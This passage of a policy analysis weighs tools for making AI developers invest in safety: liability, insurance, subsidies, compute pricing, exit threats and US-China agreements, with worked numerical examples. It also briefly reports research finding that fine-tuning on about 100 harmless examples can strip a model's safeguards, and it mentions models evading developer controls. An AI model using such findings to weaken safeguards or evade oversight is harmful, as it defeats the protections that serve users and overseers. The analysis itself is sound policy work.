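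In a survey of large companies by the venture capital firm a16z, 81% used or tested at least three families of models, and Anthropic had gained ground through its most advanced models (*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*). Customers who can switch easily can punish an unsafe developer, but they can also leave a cautious one for a rival with a better model.

Demand for safety also depends on the customer. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) expects businesses and governments to be more risk-averse than consumers, who often can't judge a product's safety and don't bear all the harm it causes. When a developer uses a model internally, no outside customer can demand safety. CNAS therefore recommends requiring developers to tell the government about severe risks from internal use, and using government purchasing to reward safer products.

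Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes, and customers have much less reason to pay for protection against them. If customers in the first example paid a tenth as much for safety, the firms would reach only 0.2 without a rule, and floors would backfire only between 0.15 and 0.2. Backfiring would matter little because there would be so little voluntary effort to lose. But the highest floor both firms could survive would also fall, from 8 to 0.8, unless the firms funded safety from what customers spend on performance.

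### What perfect enforcement hides

Both models assume that firms obey the rules. Tsoy assumes that the regulator can audit properly at a fixed cost and threaten large enough fines, which the earlier arithmetic on fines and detection makes doubtful.

In the example with a floor of 1.8, an adapter whose developer has invested nothing earns 0.18 if it complies and 0.5 if it secretly adds only 1 unit. It will therefore cheat if the expected penalty is below 0.32, and final safety will be 1, half the level the market would reach without a law. A developer that expected the cheating would go back to investing 1, so safety falls to this level only if the developer trusts the enforcement more than the adapter does.

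Weak enforcement also undermines the commitment that made both firms better off. Under floors of 2 and 4, the adapter gains 0.5 by stopping at 3. If the expected penalty is less than 0.5, the adapter stops there and the developer earns 1, less than it earned with no rule.

Companies that adapt models are also much harder to inspect than developers. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic has more than 300,000 business customers. Even if only a small fraction of them adapt models in ways that affect safety, a regulator that could examine every frontier developer couldn't examine all of those adapters.

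Inspecting only developers can also fail, because adaptation can make an AI model less safe, contrary to the assumption in both models. Training a model on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken its safeguards, according to research cited in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026). *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of hundreds of adapted models from three families in nine languages. Harmless training data with similar meanings affected safety differently depending on the language, and these effects were largely unrelated to changes in the models' general abilities. An adapter that checks only whether its product still works well could easily miss the damage.

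### Laws aimed at developers, at uses, or at both

The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to developers. A safety floor that binds only developers doesn't lower final safety in either model. At worst, it replaces safety work that customers would have done, and they would probably have done little of it for catastrophic risks. Only a rule on developers can cover what they do with their own models before anyone else adapts them. The Hugging Face breach happened during OpenAI's testing, so a law on adapters would not have applied.

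New York City's hiring law, by contrast, regulates employers' use of hiring software, although the vendor usually knows more about the product than the employer does. Rules on use suit harms that depend on the setting, such as a misread medical record. The first model is a reason to set the floor clearly above current practice, or to add one for the developer.

The EU's AI Act regulates both general models and applications. The European Commission says developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. According to its *General FAQ*, anyone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. This spares small firms a heavy burden, but the threshold measures computing power rather than danger. Further training on 100 examples would fall far below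 the threshold, even if it removed most of a model's safeguards. Any check on the modified model would have to come from the rules on applications.

A new Colorado law on AI in important decisions about people will also regulate both kinds of firm from January 2027. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the law drops an earlier duty of reasonable care but keeps duties of disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It therefore doesn't set the kind of floor that makes commitment work in the first model, though disclosure may help customers choose safer products.

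Under the Colorado law, developers and the businesses that use their systems can't shift responsibility for discrimination claims by contract, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). They can still pass on the cost through prices. In Tsoy's model, moving part of the existing liability from customers to the developer leaves safety and every firm's profit unchanged, because the developer raises its fees to match.

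## Liability, insurance, subsidies and the price of computing power

Moving liability from a business customer to the developer changes little, because the two firms can adjust the prices they charge or pay to offset it. People who never dealt with either firm can't make such an adjustment. If they can sue, the developer has more to lose from an accident and a reason to take care even when no inspector is watching.

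In the running example, the developer chooses a level of safety effort equal to its share of the loss divided by $10 billion. It bears $2 billion of the $8 billion loss, so it chooses 0.2. If it had to bear $5 billion, it would choose 0.5, and the risk would fall from 8% to 5%. If it had to bear all $8 billion, it would choose 0.8, the level the public wants.

Higher stakes also reduce the expected fine a regulator needs to impose. Keeping the developer at 0.8 takes an expected fine of $180 million if it would otherwise choose 0.2, but only $45 million if it would otherwise choose 0.5.

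### What courts can reach

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. The court has to establish the harm and who caused it, but it doesn't have to decide how much testing was enough. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if it took less than reasonable care. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, courts in practice judge reasonable care largely by what the rest of the industry does, so a developer that chooses 0.2 may owe nothing if every rival also chooses 0.2.

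Victims may struggle to prove the cause under either rule. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI to find the flaw. If outsiders with $6 billion in losses could prove their case only half the time, the developer would expect to bear $5 billion in total and would choose 0.5.

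Strict liability also raises prices, which its supporters tend to overlook. In an abstract posted on LexBlog, Mark Geistfeld notes that liability insurance often compensates people whose health insurance already covers them. Customers pay for the duplicate coverage, so strict liability can leave people worse off unless it makes them much safer. This objection is weaker for catastrophes, because few people or businesses have insurance that would cover one.

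A court award, like a fine, can't take more than a firm owns. A developer with $5 billion in assets would choose the same level of precaution, 0.5, whether a catastrophe cost $8 billion or $80 billion, although at $80 billion the public would want every known precaution. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Once compensation would bankrupt the company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

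The article's remedy is punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. This could work if small accidents have the same causes as large ones. Suppose the developer in the example also faces a 20% × (1 − s) chance of a smaller accident that does $100 million of harm. An award of $3 billion for the smaller accident would lead it to choose s = 0.8. But a court might refuse to award 30 times the harm, and the award would give the developer no reason to prevent a catastrophe with different causes.

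After the very worst catastrophes, no court would sit. Liability can't add anything then to the developer's own wish to survive.

The asset limit matters more often for start-ups than for the largest developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Cristian Trout, 2025) concludes that Google or Microsoft could pay a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. The same bill would probably bankrupt several start-ups, with the possible exception of Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion. Google's parent company and Microsoft each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so the limit matters for them only if losses reach that scale.

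### Insurance as private regulation

Insurance can overcome the asset limit because a developer pays premiums before anything goes wrong. Suppose the developer with $5 billion in assets has to insure against the full $6 billion loss to outsiders. If the insurer can see the developer's safety effort, s, and charges the expected loss, the premium is $600 million × (1 − s). The developer would choose s = 0.8 and pay $120 million.

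If the insurer can't see how much effort the developer puts into safety, it has to charge a fixed premium. The developer then saves nothing on its premium by being safer and no longer has to fear a lawsuit, so it takes less care. Economists call this moral hazard.

| Arrangement | Loss that affects the developer's choice | Safety effort | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability to outsiders | $2 billion | 0.2 | 8% |
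| Liability up to the developer's assets | $5 billion | 0.5 | 5% |
| Full insurance, premium follows safety effort | $8 billion | 0.8 | 2% |
| Full insurance, fixed premium | $2 billion | 0.2 | 8% |

Insurance can therefore make liability work better or undo it completely. It also depends on liability, because a company that nobody can sue has no liability to insure. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) includes a comment that raises this dependence as an objection to the working group's suggestion that insurance alone would make companies bear their costs.

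Trout, who works for an AI insurer, sets two conditions for insurance to reduce harm, the first being that something must already be stopping firms from taking enough care. He finds little room for improvement in ordinary product accidents and much more in catastrophes that hit outsiders. To his surprise, he concluded that firms' limited assets were not the main problem. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would act very differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash. He puts more weight on the race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that helps rivals as much as the firm that pays for it. An insurer that covered every developer would profit from such research whichever developer used it.

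The second condition is that insurers prevent more losses than moral hazard causes. They work hardest at prevention when they have a few large policies and could lose a great deal on each. Clear, strict liability also helps, because without it an insurer can save money by hiring lawyers to defeat claims instead of preventing accidents.

Other industries offer examples of both success and failure. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only nuclear power, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases premiums partly on what the inspections find. Car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates vehicles for crash safety. Insurance against large pollution accidents appears to have reduced them, while insurance against small, frequent pollution has sometimes made it worse. Trout expects the worst moral hazard from national compensation funds such as the American one for oil spills, which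 is funded mainly by a tax per barrel that is the same however careful the company is.

Insurers have generally priced new dangers well when they knew what to look for. Cyber insurers stayed profitable through the large attacks of 2017. Life insurers, which plan for pandemics, came through COVID-19 fairly well, but business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. After the September 11 attacks, affordable terrorism cover disappeared until the US government intervened. AI probably poses more unforeseen risks than nuclear power does, so Trout suggests that the law could require insurers to search systematically for new threats.

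### The case for a single insurer

Trout would require only the few frontier developers to buy insurance, and only against named catastrophes, with cover of perhaps $2 billion or more each. Unlike existing policies, these could not exclude biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. A developer also could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the developer would still be judging its own risk.

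Trout expects, based on conversations with insurers, that a few of them would offer cover of a few hundred million dollars for a premium of 6% to 10% of the insured sum, and that the market would fail much beyond $500 million. A government would have to help create the supply of larger cover. It could encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint pool if the developers did not. Either would probably be the only insurer in its market. He prefers the mutual because its members share the savings from every accident it prevents and could lend it their engineers.

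A mutual this small would spread the risk badly. If six developers each paid the $120 million premium in the example, the mutual would collect $720 million, less than an eighth of a single $6 billion claim, so it would need a large reserve or a government guarantee. Its members would also control the body that judged them. Each member would have a reason to watch the others, since it would share the cost of their accidents, but all of them would want low premiums.

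In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff (2025) expect AI insurance to have the same problems as cyber insurance. In 2012 US officials hoped that insurers would find out which defences worked and reward companies for using them. Instead, they write, most insurers relied on questionnaires and set premiums by revenue and industry. Such premiums are close to the fixed premium in the table. Insurers sometimes avoided collecting details of an attack because victims could use them in court, which made it harder to learn which defences had failed.

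Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives a more favourable account of the same history, crediting nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication a standard precaution. Trout replies that an insurer that can't price the risk exactly can still refuse to cover a developer that lacks a particular safeguard. A premium based on size also discourages reckless growth. He blames a surge in cyber claims in 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, although Schwarcz and Wolff say ransomware claims began rising in 2019.

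The record of cyber insurance is better evidence against insurance for the whole AI industry than against Trout's plan, because an insurer can't inspect thousands of small customers but could inspect five to ten. Even then, the insurer would have to measure risks that METR struggled to measure from inside Anthropic. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have the government require audits and incident reports, though they admit that regulators face many of the same difficulties. Incident reports would also give insurers some of the data they lack.

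Little of this is likely to happen without new laws. The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, according to Tech Policy Press. Several start-ups now sell AI insurance, but an employee of one of them, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, asks whether their checks will become a formality.

### Making safety cheaper

A government can also subsidize safety. Like the better techniques considered earlier, a subsidy that halved the developer's cost of effort would raise its effort to 0.4 and cut the risk to 6%. But that effort would still cost $80 million, and taxpayers would pay half. Of their $40 million, $10 million would go to effort the developer would have made anyway.

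The government could avoid that waste by subsidising only increases in spending. The developer would still choose 0.4, and the bill would fall to $30 million. But officials would have to know what the developer was spending before, and a developer that expected such a subsidy next year would have a reason to put off this year's safety work.

In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) proposes a tax credit for safety research modelled on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded companies for developing treatments for rare diseases. Drug companies already had money, and the credit changed what they spent it on. Arbel thinks AI developers might respond the same way. He notes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but gave it only 1% to 2%.

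Safety research is hard to tell from other research, partly because models often do better on safety tests just by becoming more capable. Arbel argues that a company would be irrational to devise an elaborate scheme for diverting a modest credit, but it could cheat simply by describing a project it was going to run anyway as safety research.

Paying for results avoids this. Arbel suggests a tax credit of perhaps 10% for customers who buy certified AI services, which would also influence foreign developers that sell in the United States. He would also give safer developers priority in government contracts. In the example, effort of 0.5 costs the developer an extra $45 million, so a certificate at that level must bring in at least $45 million in profit. A percentage subsidy would have to cover 60% of safety spending, or $75 million, to produce the same effort.

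Certificates still need inspectors, because a developer that cheats keeps the reward unless it is caught. With a 20% chance of detection and no other penalty, the certificate would have to be worth $225 million to deter cheating. Prizes and public rankings, which Arbel also recommends, cost much less. His evidence includes a US programme that publicly recognises safe workplaces. Its members have injury rates about half the average for their industries, though some of that gap probably exists because safer workplaces are more likely to join.

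Basic safety research needs public money for a different reason. It is a public good, so a developer that discovers a useful method bears the whole cost while its rivals can copy the result. A strong supporter of liability, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, accepts that liability can't solve this problem. Arbel would let the developer patent the method and license it to everyone for a modest fee. The government could instead pay for the research and publish it.

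### How rivals spend safety gains on speed

A safer technique lets a developer take the same action at less risk, or a bolder one at the same risk. The research group Modeling Cooperation built an interactive version of a model by Robert Trager and colleagues that shows how competition can push developers towards the bolder action.

Suppose each unit of performance adds one percentage point of risk, and a developer accepts a 4% risk to keep up with its rivals. A new technique then halves the risk per unit. At the old performance the risk would be 2%, but if every developer doubles its performance, the risk is 4% again. If no developer can exceed five units, however, the risk rises only to 2.5%.

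The model implies that safety research helps most when developers are so careless that they already build the most capable system they can, because they can't trade the added safety for more capability. Cautious developers can, so a small improvement may not reduce risk, and only a large one is sure to. In the model, safety research can even raise total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation thinks are unlikely to hold in practice.

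In the running example, making safety cheaper still raises effort when developers compete, but by less. Halving the cost of safety raises each developer's effort from 0.1 to 0.2 with the rival described earlier, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 without one.

### The price of computing power

Developers need computing power for both capability and safety, so a higher price could reduce either. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that compete for a prize and divide the computing power they buy between the two:

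performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

odds of avoiding a disaster = A × (computing power for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive a developer is. α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with computing power, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer's chance of winning the prize is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers. A disaster destroys the prize and causes every developer a further loss.

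When the developers are identical, raising the price of computing power makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the cutoff is 1, and a developer has an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster (odds of 4 to 1). A price rise then leads it to halve both uses of computing power. If θ is 2, its chance of avoiding a disaster rises to 85% (5.7 to 1), because the weaker model is much easier to make safe, but if θ is 0.5, the chance falls to 77% (3.4 to 1).

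A tax on computing power therefore relies on safety getting much harder as models improve. That seems plausible for the most dangerous abilities, but nobody has measured θ for frontier models. The government could exempt computing power used for safety, but it would have to distinguish safety work from capability work.

Subsidies to one developer have less predictable effects. A large enough subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, because rivals can barely compete and the favoured developer can focus on safety. This result assumes that the size of the prize is fixed, and it no longer strictly holds if developers also value better performance for its own sake. A smaller subsidy can raise the risk by making rivals take less care over safety as they try to catch up.

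Jensen and colleagues find that when safety gets much harder as performance increases, a government that can afford only a modest subsidy should usually give it to the more productive developer. When θ is very high, giving no subsidy is safer still.

Subsidising the more careful developer is not reliably better either. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is safer to subsidise a developer that thinks safety is difficult than a rival that thinks it is trivial. When their beliefs are closer together, subsidising the less careful developer often does more good, because it would cut more corners to catch up than the careful one would.

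Jensen and colleagues did not prove these patterns but found them by solving the model for many combinations of numbers. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, one of the three researchers calls price changes alone unpromising and thinks a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better. That would be another form of certificate, and it would need inspectors too.

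### A self-financed tax on racing

In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) proposes a tax that developers would choose to pay. The proposal builds on Tan's model, in which developers may deploy AI at an expected loss because letting a rival go first would be worse. An independent matchmaker would arrange deals in which developers share computing power, data and discoveries. Each deal would make both companies more valuable but bring deployment closer. The matchmaker would charge for the extra danger and spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

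The fee for a deal is:

fee = λe^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ

τ is the number of years of safety research before deployment, and λ is the speed at which that research makes deployment safer. Together, λe^(−λτ) is roughly the safety lost by deploying a year earlier. D is the damage from a catastrophe. The last term is the number of years by which the deal brings deployment forward, where k is the factor by which it multiplies the companies' value and μ is the yearly growth of that value.

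Suppose λ is 0.5, τ is 4 years, the damage D is $500 billion and μ is 20%. A deal that brings deployment forward by 0.2 years adds 2% to the value of two companies worth $200 billion each, a gain of $8 billion. The fee is $6.8 billion, so the companies still profit. But if they could arrange the same deal themselves for $5 billion, they would avoid the matchmaker. If D were $1 trillion, the fee would be $13.5 billion, more than the gain, so there would be no deal and no money for research.

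Kapelko assumes that private deals are expensive and that developers would not risk exclusion from later deals by going around the matchmaker. Under these and other assumptions, the research fund eventually removes the range in which developers deploy at a loss. If the fund started with little safety research, doubling its income would shorten the wait by only about 30%. A developer might deploy before that range is gone, so the scheme would have to start early.

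The most demanding assumption is that little of the research also improves capabilities. If too much of it does, the fund speeds up the race, and more money can't fix the problem. In a stricter version of the calculation, any such leakage makes a very large fund counterproductive. Kapelko would pay only for projects whose results correlate little with general capability, but accepts that some leakage would remain. There is also no agreed estimate of the damage on which the fee depends. Since the deals speed up development immediately and the research may help only later, a mistake in any of these estimates could make the scheme worse than doing nothing.

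### Comparing the tools

| Tool | What somebody has to know | Public cost | How developers could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Who caused the harm and how large it was | Running the courts | Hide the cause or hold few assets |
| Compulsory insurance | Each developer's safety effort | Low, unless the government covers the largest losses | Mislead the insurer |
| Subsidy or tax credit | Which spending is really for safety | $40 million for effort of 0.4 | Relabel other research |
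| Reward for certified models | Whether a model deserves its certificate | At least $45 million for effort of 0.5 | Cheat on the tests |
| Public safety research | Which projects are useful | The cost of the research | Spend the gain on speed |
| Dearer computing power | How quickly safety gets harder as models improve | None, and a tax would raise money | Buy computing power elsewhere |
| Self-financed tax | The damage from faster development, and which research is safe to fund | Little after the start | Arrange deals privately |

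A government can combine these tools, and liability makes the others cheaper. In the running example, a subsidy alone would have to cover 75% of the developer's safety costs to bring the developer to 0.8, at a public cost of $240 million. If the developer already bore $5 billion of the loss, a 37.5% subsidy would be enough, at a public cost of $120 million.

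## Exit, foreign rivals and political support

Fines, liability and subsidies work only on developers within a government's reach. A developer that can't profit by cheating may still decide to leave.

### When a developer would rather leave

The participation constraint compares the cost of a rule with what the developer would give up by leaving. Let M be the profit, in millions of dollars, that the developer in the running example gets from access to the regulated market. A standard of s costs it an extra 500(s − 0.2)², so it stays only if that is no more than M:

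highest standard the developer will stay for = 0.2 + √(M/500)

If M is 125, the ceiling is 0.7, which leaves a 3% chance of a catastrophe. No fine can raise that ceiling. Under a standard of 0.8, the developer would lose $180 million by complying and $125 million by leaving. A huge fine would make cheating cost more than either, but leaving would still cost less than complying.

If the government demands 0.8 anyway, the developer leaves and goes back to 0.2. The risk rises to 8%, and a catastrophe that starts abroad can still reach the country the developer left. The expected total cost to everyone is then $660 million, compared with $485 million at 0.7, and customers also lose the product. If the developer stayed, the stricter standard would save only another $5 million. Raising the standard from 0.7 to 0.8 would therefore be worthwhile only if the government were more than 97% sure that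 the developer would stay.

Developers know what access to a market is worth to them, and they have a reason to understate it. If a developer whose access is worth $180 million convinces officials that it is worth $45 million, the officials will set the standard at 0.5 instead of 0.8, and the public will lose $45 million. A developer's threat to leave is therefore weak evidence that it would leave.

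Wrongful fines also lower the ceiling. With M at 125 and a 5% chance of a wrongful $450 million fine, the developer will accept at most 0.65.

A larger market raises the ceiling. If M doubled from 125 to 250, the developer would stay for any standard up to 0.91, which is stricter than the public wants. Several jurisdictions can get the same effect by acting together. Suppose three markets are each worth $60 million to the developer:

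| Jurisdictions with the same rule | Value of access ($ million) | Highest standard the developer will stay for | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60 | 0.55 | 4.5% |
| Two | 120 | 0.69 | 3.1% |
| Three | 180 | 0.80 | 2.0% |

This works because the developer pays for safer training once, however many countries require it, but loses every market it leaves. Each country still has a reason to stay out of the group, since it would still get much of the safety and might attract the developer's offices. The arithmetic also assumes that the developer sells the same model everywhere, but it could sell only an older model in the strict countries.

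For the leading developers, access to the United States or the whole EU is probably worth far more than $125 million. Delay would also cost them more, but the possibility of exit seems to limit a single small country or American state much more than it limits the United States or the EU.

### Koonin's case against controlling development

Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, thinks exit is only part of the difficulty. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he separates rules on how people use AI, which he considers broadly feasible, from rules on developing more capable models. He argues that no government can do much to control development, because outsiders can't verify what developers do, states follow their own interests, and AI does too much good for voters to accept restraint for long.

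Koonin argues that AI has nothing comparable to the means of verification available for nuclear and biological weapons. Enrichment plants are large, fissile material is scarce, and satellites and seismic sensors can pick up signs of a nuclear weapons programme. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. He writes that training a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster looks just like running a weather forecast, and that anyone can copy a finished model in seconds.

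This argument is convincing for small models and copies, but less so for frontier training, which only a handful of firms can afford. Those firms need large data centres full of specialised chips, which the US government treats as a chokepoint. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to the chips, including through rented computing power in third countries, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Cloud companies also keep records of their customers, much as DNA companies do.

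Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what it is computing, and more efficient training methods let a developer do more with fewer chips. A government could probably verify a cap on the number of chips before it could verify a rule on how carefully a developer trains its models. Koonin wants public funding for research into how models work internally, because he expects it to make oversight easier.

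Koonin cites climate agreements as an example of countries putting self-interest first. Countries signed them, then withdrew or revised their targets when the costs became visible. He expects AI agreements to fare worse because AI also brings military power. In his view, authoritarian states could cheat in secret while democracies complied openly, so a treaty would restrain only the democracies, which worry him least.

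The climate record is evidence, but the comparison with AI leaves out how a state's own fear of disaster affects its choice. Koonin also credits treaties with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, though not stopping it. The asymmetry between democracies and their rivals is a serious objection to any limit that nobody can verify, but it mostly disappears if inspectors can see what both sides are doing.

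According to the argument from benefits, restraint would turn oncologists, farmers, teachers and software developers against the government. Nuclear restraint did not require voters to give up benefits such as better cancer tests. The argument is a strong objection to a ban on AI but a weaker one to a limit on the next generation of models, because existing models would stay in use. Even the strictest pause proposed by the AI Futures Project would devote all computing power to serving customers. Customers would still lose whatever the delayed models could have done for them, and that loss would grow with each year of delay.

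Koonin also questions the comparison between AI developers and banks. A bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, so it can't escape its supervisors. An AI developer could "relocate, distribute, or open-source". But a developer that moved its headquarters would still want American and European customers, and a rule on sales there would still apply. It would also need a host country with enough chips and electricity. A model published for anyone to download can't be recalled, but its developer gives up much of the revenue that made it worth building. The threat to publish is more credible from developers that already publish their models.

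Together, the premises are a good argument against a treaty to control every AI project in the world, but they don't rule out binding limits on five or ten companies that depend on scarce chips and rich customers. Koonin's own programme would make American developers keep detailed records for a government body, and he sees merit in giving examiners the power to require fixes. His other proposals include stronger defences and narrow agreements on issues like autonomous weapons and AI-assisted design of biological weapons. He may be too optimistic about rules on how AI is used, given that New York City can't tell which employers are breaking its hiring law.

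He opposes any rule that slows Western developers alone, which he calls "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". The strength of that objection depends on the size of the West's lead. A three-month delay would erase a two-month lead but leave most of a two-year lead intact.

### Can mutual fear support an agreement?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace of AGI development. In the model, one of them will build AGI first. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost that represents the added risk of catastrophe.

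Suppose the winner gains 100 and the other country gains 20 from using the technology. At equal speeds each has a 50% chance of winning, and a country at the normal pace has a 30% chance against one that accelerates. Their formulas then give each country these expected payoffs:

| What a country does | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the normal pace, as its rival does | 60 | 60 |
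| Accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
| Keeps the normal pace while its rival accelerates | 34 | 14 |
| Accelerates, as its rival does | 50 | 30 |

When the shared cost is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer the normal pace. When the shared cost is 30, neither wants to accelerate alone, so an agreement can hold. The threshold is 16, which is how much a country's expected winnings rise if it accelerates alone.

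Agreement is easier when countries choose repeatedly. In another version, they choose again each round until AGI arrives, and one act of cheating starts a permanent race. If each round is a year with a 10% chance of AGI, and both speeds bring the same returns in the meantime, the shared cost needed for agreement falls from 16 to 1.6. A country that cheats gains an advantage only if AGI arrives that same year, but the race it starts lasts until AGI arrives.

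The threat works only if the other country notices the cheating. With a shared loss of 10, the agreement would survive cheating that stayed hidden for nine years. If AGI had a 40% chance of arriving each year, cheating hidden for just two years would break it. Inspectors therefore have to detect cheating faster as AGI gets closer, which is when secrecy is most valuable.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar conclusion about a complete halt. If losing control of the AI is nine times as bad as winning is good, neither country wants to build alone once the chance of losing control exceeds 10%. If it is only twice as bad, the cutoff is a third. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect these cutoffs, because a country can't lose to a rival that has stopped.

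The essay quotes an opponent, Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence doesn't carry over to AGI. A state can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but building an AGI and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that kept its promise could not retaliate if a rival secretly succeeded. This is a good objection to trusting a pact blindly, but the essay's model can be used to calculate how much trust a pact needs. Suppose there is a 20% chance of losing control, and losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, a country should stop if it is at least 44% sure that its rival has stopped. If losing the race is three times as bad as that, the country needs to be at least 62% sure.

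In both models, the two countries hold the same beliefs about the danger. If American leaders put the chance of losing control at 20% and Chinese leaders put it at 3%, or the reverse, the less worried side would still want to build. Fear can support an agreement only if each government is afraid enough and has reason to think the other is too.

### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which match closely except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither quoted text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI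 tensions* that it was unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention military AI. Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but Xinhua presents this as his view, not as a joint commitment. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge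 of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

The two governments have agreed in writing on a way to talk, but not on limits to development or on inspections. That fits Koonin's prediction that countries will agree to narrow measures that require little of them. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump had rejected global regulation of AI, and Bessent said after the meeting that American developers had to keep their lead. An incident channel could still prevent a false alarm from ending a future pact, and regular talks could show each government how worried the other is. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

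### Getting a law adopted and keeping it

Governments also struggle to adopt and keep domestic rules, which don't require a foreign rival's agreement. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, less than a week before many of them were due to apply. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But the EU's powers over developers of general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

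The delay was defensible because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. But a postponement also affects how seriously companies take the next deadline. In the running example, an expected fine of $90 million lets the regulator enforce a standard of up to 0.62. If the developer must choose its safety effort now and sees an even chance that legislators will postpone the rule, the expected fine halves and the highest enforceable standard falls to 0.5.

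In the United States, Congress has not yet agreed on a frontier law. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that senators disagreed over how far to go, even on the bill most likely to pass that year. According to Koonin, the White House's voluntary testing order of June 2026 replaced a more ambitious draft, which Trump withdrew because he didn't want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

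Anthropic contributed a confidential draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

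The bill would also have pre-empted, or overridden, some state laws. Industry has a reasonable argument for a single national rule. Koonin counts some 370 AI-related measures in state legislatures in 2026. A developer can't sensibly train a different model for every state, so the strictest state may set policy for people who never voted for its legislators. A high bar for blocking a model also makes it harder for officials to punish a firm they dislike.

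Safety advocates objected that Anthropic's draft bill would have used up a rare chance to pass something better. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft turned existing proposals into legislative language and left out some of what the company wanted, partly because its ideas on pacing were so new. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) answers that legislators will treat a company's draft as what it is asking for, so a weak draft weakens the final compromise. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety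 backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

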